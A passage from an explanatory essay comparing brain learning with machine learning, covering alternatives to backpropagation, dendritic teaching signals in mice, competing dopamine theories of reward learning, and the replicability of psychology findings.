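Predictive coding takes a different approach. Each layer's activity generates a prediction of the next layer's, and the network tries to make all the prediction errors small at once. For the chain, with *h* as the middle unit's activity and *y* as the output, the quantity to reduce is:

E = ½(*h* − *w*₁)² + ½(*y* − *w*₂*h*)²

When the network responds to its input with no target set, *h* is 0.5, *y* is 1 and both errors are zero. To teach it, the method holds the output at the target, 2, and lets *h* adjust. The best compromise is *h* = 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output. The weights change only after *h* has settled. Each changes by the error at the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from, so *w*₁ rises by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and *w*₂ by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. When the output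 is no longer held at 2, the network produces 1.96.

Every change depends on quantities at the two ends of the connection, so no weight update requires an error sent directly from a distant layer. Al Mubasher and Awad also count predictive coding as free of weight transport, which is a little generous. The output error is multiplied by *w*₂ on its way to *h*, so a brain would still need two connections of similar strength running in opposite directions. A local rule could keep them matched, as in the Kolen–Pollack method.

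In what Rafal Bogacz and colleagues call prospective configuration, neural activity first moves towards what it should be after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity easier to reproduce. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity follows.

The order matters when one unit feeds several outputs. Suppose the middle unit also feeds a second output through another weight of 2, and this output is already correct at 1. Backpropagation leaves the second output's weight alone because its error is zero. When *w*₁ rises to 0.7, the first output improves to 1.435, but the second rises to 1.4. In predictive coding, an error appears at the second output as soon as *h* starts to change, and that output's weight adjusts to compensate. After one round, the first output is 1.73 and the second is 1.21. If brains learn this way, the violinist could correct one note with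 less damage to the others.

The two methods give nearly the same result when the output moves only slightly towards its target. Moving it a hundredth of the way, to 1.01, makes *h* settle at 0.504, and *w*₁ then changes almost exactly four times as much as *w*₂. The ratio was four with backpropagation and about 2.2 when the output was held fully at its target. Predictive coding can therefore be a way of carrying out backpropagation or a rival to it, depending on how far the output is moved towards its target.

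Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. In the chain, a backward connection learns to reconstruct the middle unit's activity from the output, which at first means multiplying the output by 0.5. Given the target output of 2, it produces a target of 1 for the middle unit, and *w*₁ changes to bring that unit's activity closer to 1. This method doesn't require copying *w*₂, and a target can be an ordinary positive level of activity even when the error would be negative.

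This goes wrong when the reconstruction is inaccurate. If the backward connection multiplies by 0.6, a network whose output is correct at 1 still receives a middle target of 0.6, which worsens a good weight. Difference target propagation fixes this by adding only the difference between two reconstructions, one from the target output and one from the actual output. When the output is already correct, the difference is zero and nothing changes.

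### Dendrites and bursts

Some theories put the forward signal and the teaching signal in different parts of the same neuron. In pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, signals from the senses tend to arrive near the cell body, while feedback from other areas tends to arrive on the distant apical dendrites. The neuron could therefore receive both signals at once instead of in separate phases. The mouse experiments that found different plasticity rules on different dendrites fit this idea, though they did not test it.

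Galloni and colleagues built a detailed version called dendritic target propagation. In their model, feedback from higher layers excites a neuron's apical dendrite, and nearby inhibitory cells learn to cancel that excitation during ordinary responses. When the network is given the right answer, the output neurons' activity shifts towards it, which changes the feedback to lower layers. The inhibitory cells have not learned to cancel this change, so it remains in each dendrite as an error signal. Excess excitation means the neuron should have been more active, and excess inhibition means it should have been less active, so the dendrite can signal negative errors as well as positive ones. This signal changes the neuron's synapses and also shifts its firing slightly, which passes the correction on to the layer below.

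This works only if the inhibitory cells learn. When the researchers left those cells' incoming connections at their random starting values, the cancelling failed and the network classified digits poorly. Even the working model receives the picture first and the answer afterwards, so it still partly relies on separate phases.

In another family of theories, a neuron uses single pulses to report its activity and bursts of several rapid pulses to send errors, so one pathway can carry both. In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, Greedy, Zhu and colleagues propose that feedback controls the balance of excitation and inhibition in a neuron's dendrites, which in turn controls burst-dependent changes in synapses. Their simulations learned image recognition and reward-driven tasks. Liao and colleagues call sending both signals on one pathway elegant,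 but note that nobody has firmly established that bursts carry errors.

None of this explains how a brain could assign credit to activity that is already over. One possible explanation is an eligibility trace, a temporary record at a synapse of recent activity on both sides of it. If a teaching signal arrives before the trace fades, the synapse changes. A method called e-prop uses such traces to train networks of simulated spiking neurons as events unfold, without working backwards through a stored sequence. These networks have learned to recognise speech sounds and play simple video games almost as well as networks trained with the standard method.

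### How well the alternatives scale

Nearly any sensible rule can train a small network, so researchers test these methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Feedback alignment, which uses fixed random feedback, does poorly there. Al Mubasher and Awad report that it reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy in a 2018 comparison, and that target propagation failed. Etter describes later forms of difference target propagation as increasingly comparable to backpropagation on image tasks. In two recent experiments and the survey, other methods come close to backpropagation on ImageNet.

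| Method | Correct on ImageNet | Backpropagation, same network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random feedback sent directly to each part of the network | 44.2% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Learned nonlinear feedback sent directly to each part | 61.3% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Kolen–Pollack | 76.1% | 77.1% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Predictive coding, five guesses allowed | 86.8% | 87.8% | Kerjan and colleagues |

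The first two results come from Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*. They argue that fixed feedback is weak because the correct feedback changes with what every later unit is doing. They therefore gave each part of the network a small helper network that learns to imitate everything above it, and derived the feedback from the helper. The improvement is large, but the method is closer to backpropagation than the paper's title suggests. For the ImageNet test, they divided the network into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. They also trained the helpers by gradient descent.

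Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) were the first to train a predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet photographs, in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They nudged the output instead of holding it at the target. In their best version, the network settles twice, once with the output nudged towards the right answer and once with it nudged away, and the weights change according to the difference between the two settled states. They concede that comparing two states is harder to justify as neuroscience, though a version that needs only one state also did well. As the nudge shrinks, the corrections approach backpropagation's. The result therefore shows that a network can obtain something close to backpropagation's corrections by settling, but it offers little support for prospective configuration, which differs most from backpropagation when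 activity moves a long way.

The dendritic and burst theories have not reached this scale. Galloni and colleagues trained their network on handwritten digits. A related method, dendritic localized learning, has trained several modern types of network with competitive results, but only on smaller image collections and subsets of ImageNet. Even the full ImageNet is a modest test by 2026 standards, and none of these methods has trained anything like a leading language model. Al Mubasher and Awad found no alternative that drops all of backpropagation's implausible assumptions and also matches its scale and range.

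This is weak evidence about brains in either direction. Engineers have spent decades designing chips and network structures that suit backpropagation, so other methods are at a disadvantage. Brains may also learn with a less effective rule. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, has suggested that it may be better than whatever the brain uses. If a method does scale well, that shows only that it could support difficult learning.

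Comparisons with recorded brain activity are more relevant, but they can mislead as well. Lin and colleagues trained networks on a decision-making task and compared them with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. At high accuracy, networks trained with their method resembled the recordings more than networks trained with backpropagation did. However, different learning rules can produce similar activity, so the better match doesn't show which rule the brain uses. To identify the rule, researchers need to observe the teaching signals.

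### Looking for teaching signals in mice

A study published in *Nature* in February 2026 came closer to this than any before it. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues at MIT asked whether the brain sends individual neurons teaching signals suited to their own roles or broadcasts one signal, such as "that went well", to all of them. Harnett told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that broadcasting works but is inefficient, because every neuron gets the same signal even if some should become more active and others less.

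It is hard to know which message a neuron ought to receive. Anyone can calculate the right correction in the chain of two weights, but nobody knows how a given neuron in a brain affects behaviour. Francioni gives the example of someone learning the piano. He could record changes in the player's brain that accompany improvement, but he could not make the person play better by adjusting neurons, because he would not know which ones to turn up or down. Without that knowledge, a researcher who recorded a teaching signal could not tell whether it was correct.

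The team solved this by choosing the neurons' roles themselves, as described in an earlier preprint of the study, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each of six mice and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity directly into an action, rotated a striped pattern on a screen based on these neurons' activity. Activity in the first group turned the stripes towards horizontal, and activity in the second turned them away from it. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the neurons' existing activity would reach it about half the time.

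The mice practised for 14 days, succeeding in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. They improved mainly by reducing activity in the second group, while the first group stayed about as active as before. Because the two groups were intermingled, a general rise or fall in activity across the area could not explain the improvement.

The researchers measured calcium at two heights on each neuron's main dendrite, one near the cell body and one farther up. The two signals usually rose together, so the team predicted the upper signal from the lower one and looked at the difference between the predicted and measured values. A broadcast signal would make this difference change in the same way in both groups, while neuron-specific signals should make it change in opposite ways.

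When the stripes were turning towards the target, the upper dendrites were relatively more active in the first group and relatively less active in the second. When the stripes were turning away, the pattern reversed. The team saw this in all six mice, and it remained when they looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. The computer had assigned the roles at random, so no existing wiring could have given each group the right sign in advance. The difference between the groups was small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation, and was clear only across hundreds of measurements.

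To test whether the signals mattered, the team used light in a second set of mice to switch on inhibitory cells that suppress the upper dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice did not learn. Their success rate late in training was 56%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. This is good evidence that learning the task requires normal activity in these dendrites, but weaker evidence that it requires the teaching signals in particular, because the inhibition was not very selective. In separate recordings, it also cut the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by about four fifths. The researchers recalibrated the interface for the quieter neurons, which makes it less likely that the mice failed because they could not reach the target, but the neurons may still have been too quiet to learn normally.

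Harnett calls the finding the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. It counts against theories in which the cortex learns only from a broadcast signal. It does not show that the cortex uses backpropagation, because target propagation and the dendritic and burst theories also give each neuron its own signal. The dendrites tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, which fits badly with backpropagation because backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues suggest that their data might also fit difference target propagation, since the dendritic activity seemed to contain a target for the cell body.

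The researchers don't yet know where the signals come from. Higher areas of the cortex might send them, chemicals such as dopamine might carry them, or the local circuit might produce them. The experiment also did not follow individual synapses, so the signals may steer a neuron's activity from moment to moment without causing the lasting changes that make up learning. The interface connected the chosen neurons directly to the screen, so the task did not require the mouse to pass an error back through several layers of neurons, where weight transport becomes a problem.

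Harnett says that fifty years of studies have revealed many ways to change the strength of connections, but that the field does not understand "how those changes are orchestrated to actually produce efficient learning". Critics are probably right that brains do not run backpropagation the way computers do, but they cannot yet say what brains do instead, or how much the resulting corrections differ from those backpropagation would make.

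## Does dopamine teach the brain the way a reward signal teaches a machine?

Dopamine is the best-known case of a brain signal that appears to match a quantity from machine learning. Certain neurons in the midbrain release this chemical messenger over wide areas of the brain, including the striatum, which helps to select actions. Since the late 1990s, the leading theory has been that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and that the animal learns from this signal. But a February 2026 study found that mice learn from rewards in a pattern that standard versions of the theory do not predict.

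### Learning from errors in prediction

The idea that surprise drives learning came from psychology. Early experiments had shown that pairing a cue with an outcome does not always make an animal connect the two. If shocks come just as often without a tone as with one, the animal does not learn to freeze at the tone. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, describe how Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972. They proposed that an animal learns only when the outcome differs from its prediction, and that the prediction then moves part of the way towards the outcome:

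new *V* = *V* + α(*R* − *V*)

*V* is the predicted reward, *R* is the actual reward and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and a tone always comes before one drop of juice, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. When several cues are present, the error is the reward minus the sum of their predictions. The same rule works for shocks, and the cage counts as a cue. An animal that often gets shocks in a cage comes to expect them there, so a shock after the tone surprises it less and it learns little about the tone.

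The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores the timing within it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto dealt with this by developing temporal-difference learning, which compares predictions from one moment to the next. The error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of the current one:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(current)

Value here means the future reward the learner predicts. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner changes the value of the current moment by α times the error.

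Suppose a tone sounds, a short pause follows and then a drop of juice arrives. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every value starts at zero. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so for simplicity the value before the tone stays at zero.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the pause starts | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
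| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial the pause already has value, so its start produces an error that raises the value of the tone. Eventually the only error comes when the tone starts, because the tone predicts the juice and nothing predicts the tone. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error when it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

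In this way, a learner can credit early events for a reward that comes much later, such as a win at the end of a game. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay defending temporal-difference learning, gives the example of TD-Gammon, a program that used the method to reach human-level backgammon in the 1990s. Temporal-difference learning was also a model of animal learning from the start, so its later match with the brain is a little less surprising.

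### The match with dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys matched temporal-difference errors. Schultz reviews the evidence in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024). The neurons fire in a short burst when an unexpected reward arrives. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they burst at the cue and do not respond to the reward. If the reward doesn't come, their firing drops below its usual rate at the moment the reward was due. If the reward comes late, their firing drops at the expected time and rises when the reward arrives. A reinforcement learning program receives a reward and calculates the error from it. According to this theory, dopamine corresponds to the error, so the usual comparison between dopamine and a machine's reward signal is slightly inaccurate.

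Other experiments suggest that the bursts cause learning. Rodents and monkeys repeat actions when researchers respond by activating their dopamine neurons. The neurons also start to respond to cues that come before the stimulation, and their firing drops if the stimulation doesn't follow. *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates* (Mah, Golden and Constantinople, 2024) describes the usual account, in which the strength of synapses from the cortex onto the striatum represents how much reward to expect in a situation, and dopamine changes those synapses in proportion to the prediction error. Because dopamine spreads widely, it is more like a signal broadcast to many neurons than one tailored to each.

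Later work found more detail than the original theory required. In standard temporal-difference learning, a value is an average. Some machine-learning systems instead learn the whole range of possible rewards, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) connects this approach with dopamine. It can work by making several predictions that give different weights to positive errors, when the reward is larger than predicted, and negative errors, when it is smaller. Suppose a cue predicts either 1 or 9 drops of juice with equal probability. If positive and negative errors count equally, the prediction settles around the average, 5. If positive errors count three times as much, it settles around 7, where 3 × (9 − 7) equals 7 − 1. If negative errors count three times as much, it settles around 3. Together, the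 three predictions show that the reward varies, which the average alone does not show.

*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence that some dopamine neurons switch from a dip in firing to a burst at a smaller reward than others. This switching point is related to how strongly each neuron responds to good and bad surprises. Researchers could also reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' activity.

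In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount the future. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps away and a reward of 0.66 one step away both have a value of 0.59. With a γ of 0.5, their values are 0.03 and 0.33. A learner that uses both discount factors can distinguish a large, distant reward from a smaller one close by. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that the timescale varies between parts of the striatum in rats.

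Masset told Harvard University that researchers used to think the differences between neurons were noise. Explaining them is a success for temporal-difference learning, but each addition makes the theory harder to refute, because it now covers a broad family of models. No version explains everything dopamine neurons do. Schultz notes that dopamine activity also changes with movement, arousal and risk.

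### What happens when rewards are further apart

Models of learning from dopamine usually assume that an animal learns a certain amount from each trial, so more trials in an hour should mean more learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues tested this in mice in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026). They held each thirsty mouse's head still in front of a spout, played a quarter-second tone and delivered a drop of sugar water about a second later. One group of 19 mice had about a minute between trials, and another 19 had about ten minutes. Both groups trained for about an hour a day, so the first group got 50 trials a day and the second got 6. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick after the tone but before the sugar water came.

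The ten-minute mice learned after 8.8 trials on average and the one-minute mice after 94, excluding two one-minute mice that never showed they had learned. Removing nine out of ten trials had therefore not delayed learning. If every trial taught the same amount, both groups would have needed the same number of trials, and the ten-minute mice would have taken ten times as long.

The team then trained smaller groups with 30 seconds, five minutes or an hour between trials. The total time in the table is the interval multiplied by the number of trials.

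| Time between trials | Average trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were between 30 seconds and ten minutes apart, the amount a mouse learned from each trial rose in proportion to the time between them. When trials were an hour apart, mice needed nearly three times as many trials to learn as the 1.3 predicted by that proportion.

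The researchers also measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in learning from rewards. The tone began to trigger dopamine after 3.6 trials in the ten-minute mice and 36 in the one-minute mice, well before either group began to lick. Similarly, mice learning to fear a sound needed a third as many shocks when the shocks were three times as far apart.

Having fewer trials each day did not explain the faster learning. It might have made each trial more novel, or given the mice more sleep per trial to consolidate what they had learned, but mice that had six trials a day, a minute apart, learned about as slowly as the ordinary one-minute mice. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials made no significant difference. The number of sounds did not explain the result either. When the team played an unrewarded tone of a different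 pitch about once a minute, mice with ten minutes between rewards still learned in nine trials.

The team also gave some mice in the ten-minute group chocolate milk between trials. These mice learned after 12 trials, slightly more than usual. The rule would have predicted about 27 trials if chocolate milk and sugar water had counted as the same reward. The relevant interval therefore seems to be mainly the time between rewards of the same kind.

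In the main experiments, the time between tones equalled the time between rewards. To separate the two, the researchers gave another group of mice a reward after only half the tones. These mice heard a tone every minute but got a reward every two minutes on average. They learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as the one-minute mice, and after roughly the same number of tones, so leaving out half the rewards did not slow their learning. They did lick less after the tone once they had learned. Two of the ten mice never reliably licked after the tone, but it came to trigger dopamine in them too.

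### Working back from a reward

Burke and colleagues explain these results with a rival theory called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), which Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues published in 2022. In temporal-difference learning, the animal learns what tends to follow a cue, whereas in ANCCR an important event such as a reward triggers learning, and the brain looks back for what came before it.

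The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 rewards, each just after a tone. A tone came before every reward, but a reward came after only 10% of the tones. To decide whether to lick at a tone, the animal needs the second figure, which Bayes' rule gives from the first:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Here that is 1 × 10/100, or 0.1.

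Under this theory, the interval matters because the brain has to combine two estimates, how often tones come before rewards and how common tones and rewards are, and the result makes sense only if both cover the same stretch of time. Suppose that stretch is an hour. With a reward every minute, the hour contains 60 rewards, so each should shift the first estimate by about a sixtieth. With a reward every ten minutes, it contains six, so each should shift the estimate by about a sixth. An animal rewarded every ten minutes therefore learns ten times as much from each reward as one rewarded every minute, and both learn the same amount in an hour.

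Namboodiri's team realised soon after publishing the theory that it made this prediction, he told PsyPost (*Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*). That counts in the theory's favour, because explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) confirmed another of its predictions in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as a reward approaches, and in their experiments it did so only when the gaps between trials were short.

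In simulations by Burke and colleagues, the best-fitting standard temporal-difference model needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart, whereas the mice did not. A version whose learning rate rose with the time between trials matched the mice better, but Burke and colleagues consider this change ad hoc. Temporal-difference learning updates its values at every moment, so the theory doesn't explain why the time between rewards should determine the size of an update.

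The mice that were rewarded after only half the tones provided another test. In the worked example, the pause has a value of 0.5 after one trial, so missing juice on the second trial would produce an error of −0.5 before the tone produced any error. The order was reversed in the mice, whose dopamine began to respond to the tone after 25 unrewarded trials on average but dipped for a missing reward only after 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified temporal-difference model, in which the animal learns the timing of the reward later, might explain this.

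A more familiar explanation for the effect of the interval is that the brain replays a rewarded trial while it waits for the next one, so a long gap adds many unseen trials. Burke and colleagues reply that the frequent unrewarded tones should then have competed for replay and slowed learning, but learning was no slower. If the brain mainly replays rewarded events, the two explanations are hard to distinguish, and replay might even be how the brain works back from a reward.

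### Evidence for temporal-difference learning

Qian and colleagues had already found a result that is hard to explain with ANCCR. They trained mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. Then they doubled the number of rewards. Some mice got the extra water without warning, and others got it after a new odour, C. Extra water without warning made the mice lick less at odour A and reduced their dopamine response to it. When the extra water followed odour C, the mice kept licking at odour A and their dopamine response to it fell much less. The researchers recorded dopamine in only 13 mice, eight that got the extra water without warning and five that got it after odour C.

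Odour A came before half of all rewards in both conditions, so ANCCR, which looks back from each reward, predicts a similar change in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of the theory's parameter values, and none reproduced the results.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the time between trials has a value of its own. The response to odour A depends on how much value rises when the odour appears. If the odour has a value of 0.7 and the moment before it has a value of 0.1, the rise is 0.6, ignoring discounting. If free water raises the earlier value to 0.4, the rise is only 0.3. When odour C signals the extra water, the water is further from the waiting period, so it counts for less and raises the value of waiting by less. The response to odour A therefore falls less.

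The model's success depended on how it represented the wait. A version that gave the wait no value, as the worked example did, predicted no change in the response to odour A. A version that timed the wait perfectly predicted a fall in both groups. The best version assumed that a mouse is unsure whether it is early or late in the wait and becomes more confident over time that the next trial is near.

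Qian and colleagues also trained small artificial networks on the same sequences of odours and water, using only temporal-difference errors, and the networks developed a similar representation of the wait without being given one. This matters because choosing a representation to fit the data could make almost any theory look good. The networks show that such a representation can be learned, though Qian and colleagues acknowledge that brains could not plausibly train in the same way. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) treats the study as support for prediction errors against their recent challengers.

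The Transmitter essay describes another experiment that ANCCR has trouble explaining. In virtual reality, researchers suddenly moved mice closer to a reward or farther from it. Dopamine briefly rose after forward moves and fell after backward ones, as it should if it tracks moment-to-moment changes in value. Jeong's team said ANCCR could reproduce this, but the essay disputes that, based on the output of their code. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips more when a 90% likely reward fails to arrive than when a 10% likely one does.

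One brain circuit even seems to perform the calculation. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that stimulating certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens makes dopamine neurons fire a burst and then go quiet. The delayed drop in firing roughly subtracts the previous input from the current one, as the temporal-difference formula requires. Dopamine neurons responded similarly in untrained mice, so the circuit does not have to learn this response. Namboodiri told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares the current moment with the previous one.

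### The dispute in 2026

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, replied that Qian's mice may have generalised between odours. If a mouse treats odours A and C as partly the same, then when C announces the extra water, every reward still follows a familiar kind of cue. Unannounced water breaks that pattern. As support, they note that Qian's mice learned very quickly to respond to C. ANCCR can account for the results once generalisation is added, but they admit that neither ANCCR nor the prediction-error models naturally include it. The addition was therefore made after the fact, as was the better representation of the wait in the prediction-error models.

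Their own experiments are harder to dismiss. Mice learned that either of two tones, A and B, could lead to sugar water. The researchers then played tone A without sugar water until the mice stopped licking in response. When the rewards returned, mice that had heard only tone A during this phase relearned within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. Mice that had also continued to get sugar water after tone B relearned tone A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

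According to ANCCR, each reward after tone B weakens the link from rewards back to tone A, because tone A did not precede that reward. Suppressing dopamine during those rewards preserved the memory. In another group, the rewards after tone B came in separate sessions over the days after the mice had stopped licking at tone A, and they still impaired relearning. Prediction-error theories usually explain fast relearning by assuming that the animal treats the unrewarded period as a new situation and keeps its old memory intact, so rewards after a different tone days later should not damage that memory. Qian's type of network also failed to reproduce the difference in relearning.

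Supporters of temporal-difference learning still have to explain that result, the late dips and the proportional effect of the interval. Qian and colleagues concede that their models don't produce this proportional effect when the learning rate and other settings stay fixed. A variable learning rate is plausible, however. Mah and colleagues found that rats learn faster just after the rewards on offer have changed, while dopamine still tracks the error but does not reflect the faster learning. Some other mechanism might therefore set the learning rate, but supporters would still have to explain why the rate depends on the time between rewards. The same finding is awkward for ANCCR, in which dopamine helps to control how much an animal learns. Supporters of ANCCR also have to explain the virtual-reality jumps and the graded dips, and to show that generalisation can predict new results in addition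 to explaining Qian's.

In both theories, unexpected rewards trigger dopamine release and dopamine affects learning, but the theories differ on what the brain calculates with it. Because of this difference, even one of the most successful matches between neuroscience and machine learning does not justify a confident claim that a temporal-difference program learns as an animal does.

### What counting trials leaves out

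The results matter for the efficiency standard whichever theory is right. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or trial. A program that learned to predict a reward after 50 trials would need about half as many trials as the one-minute mice and nearly six times as many as the ten-minute mice, although both groups of mice learned the same thing. The ten-minute mice were about ten times as efficient per trial, but the two groups were equally efficient per hour of training.

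The number of trials therefore means little without the time between rewards, and a machine may have no equivalent interval. In ordinary training, a program that waits ten minutes before processing the next example makes the same change to its weights as one that continues immediately. A researcher could compare total time instead, but a computer's training time depends on the speed of its chips.

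The count also depends on how researchers measure learning. The one-minute mice needed 36 trials by the dopamine measure and 94 by licking. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that when researchers gave mice extra unannounced rewards, licking followed the dopamine response more closely than it followed the value the mice should have learned. Licking may therefore be a poor measure of how much a mouse has learned.

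Burke and colleagues demonstrated the rule only for simple conditioning in mice, with a sound followed closely by a reward or a shock. People also tend to learn more from each study session when they space the sessions out, but that does not show that their learning follows the same proportion. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills need repetition for other reasons, such as the need to learn to tell a 440-hertz tone from a 444-hertz one. A violinist could not expect to learn as much from playing a scale once every ten minutes as from playing it ten times in that period.

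## How far can research findings about human learning be trusted?

Psychologists have shown many times that people remember more when they space out their study. Many other published findings about learning did not appear again when someone repeated the experiment, including one that researchers had used to argue that infants can do something certain neural networks cannot. Since 2011, large teams have repeated many psychology studies with new data to see whether the results appear again. These replications give us a rough idea of how much of the literature is reliable.

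### Why published findings fail to replicate

Most psychologists judge an experiment by whether its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would have less than a 5% probability of producing a difference at least as large as the one observed. An experiment that tests a false hypothesis therefore has a 5% chance of seeming to support it. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and it rises with the size of the effect and the number of participants.

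Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, in experiments with 35% power. They detect 35 of the true ones. Of the 900 false ones, 5%, or 45, also produce significant results. If journals print only significant results, they print 80 findings, of which 35, or 44%, are true. With enough participants to raise the power to 80%, the researchers detect 80 true hypotheses and still get 45 false positives, so 64% of the printed findings are true.

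The assumption that 10% of the hypotheses are true is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. If half of them were true, even 35% power would give 175 true findings and 25 false ones, so 88% of the findings would be true. Someone who tests a small variation on a familiar memory effect will probably be right more often than someone who tests a startling idea, so there is no reason to expect the same failure rate in every branch of psychology.

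Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. Researchers often express the strength of a relationship as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. With 30 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every significant result from a study of that size overstates it by at least 80%.

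Flexible analysis makes false positives more common. A researcher who wants to know whether music helps students to learn could measure recall, speed, confidence, mood and attention, and report whichever of them improved. With five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one is significant by luck is 23%. If every researcher did this, the 900 false hypotheses would produce about 204 significant results instead of 45. Flexible analysis doesn't require dishonesty, because it is easy to decide after seeing the data that two participants weren't paying attention, or that ten more are needed.

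Finally, journals and researchers tend not to publish unsuccessful experiments. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers and estimated that 90% of their reported results were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis were true, experiments with 35% power would be expected to produce significant results only 35% of the time.

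### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. The replication teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered those plans publicly before collecting data. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported positive results. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications.

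The strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than either team's expertise did. Replications succeeded 63% of the time when chance alone would have produced the original result less than one time in a thousand, but 18% of the time when the original result was barely statistically significant. Surprising findings were also less likely to replicate.

The newest large project is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner and nearly 300 co-authors tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, education, economics and other social sciences. Most of their replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. The usual test of replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, and 49% of the papers passed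 it. The rate was also 49% for the 58 psychology papers. It was 63% for education, but with only 13 papers that is weak evidence that education research is more replicable. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in what the researchers measured, to 0.10 in the replications, which accounts for 1%.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The new sample may have differed in some way that matters, or the replication may have missed a real effect. People also disagree about what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success, which gave rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, showed by simulation that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a verdict. López-Nicolás then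 combined each pair of SCORE studies using methods that correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, between 59% and 81% of the pairs gave evidence of some effect, but its estimated size was much closer to the replication's figure than to the original's. Many of the disputed effects may therefore be real but far smaller than first reported.

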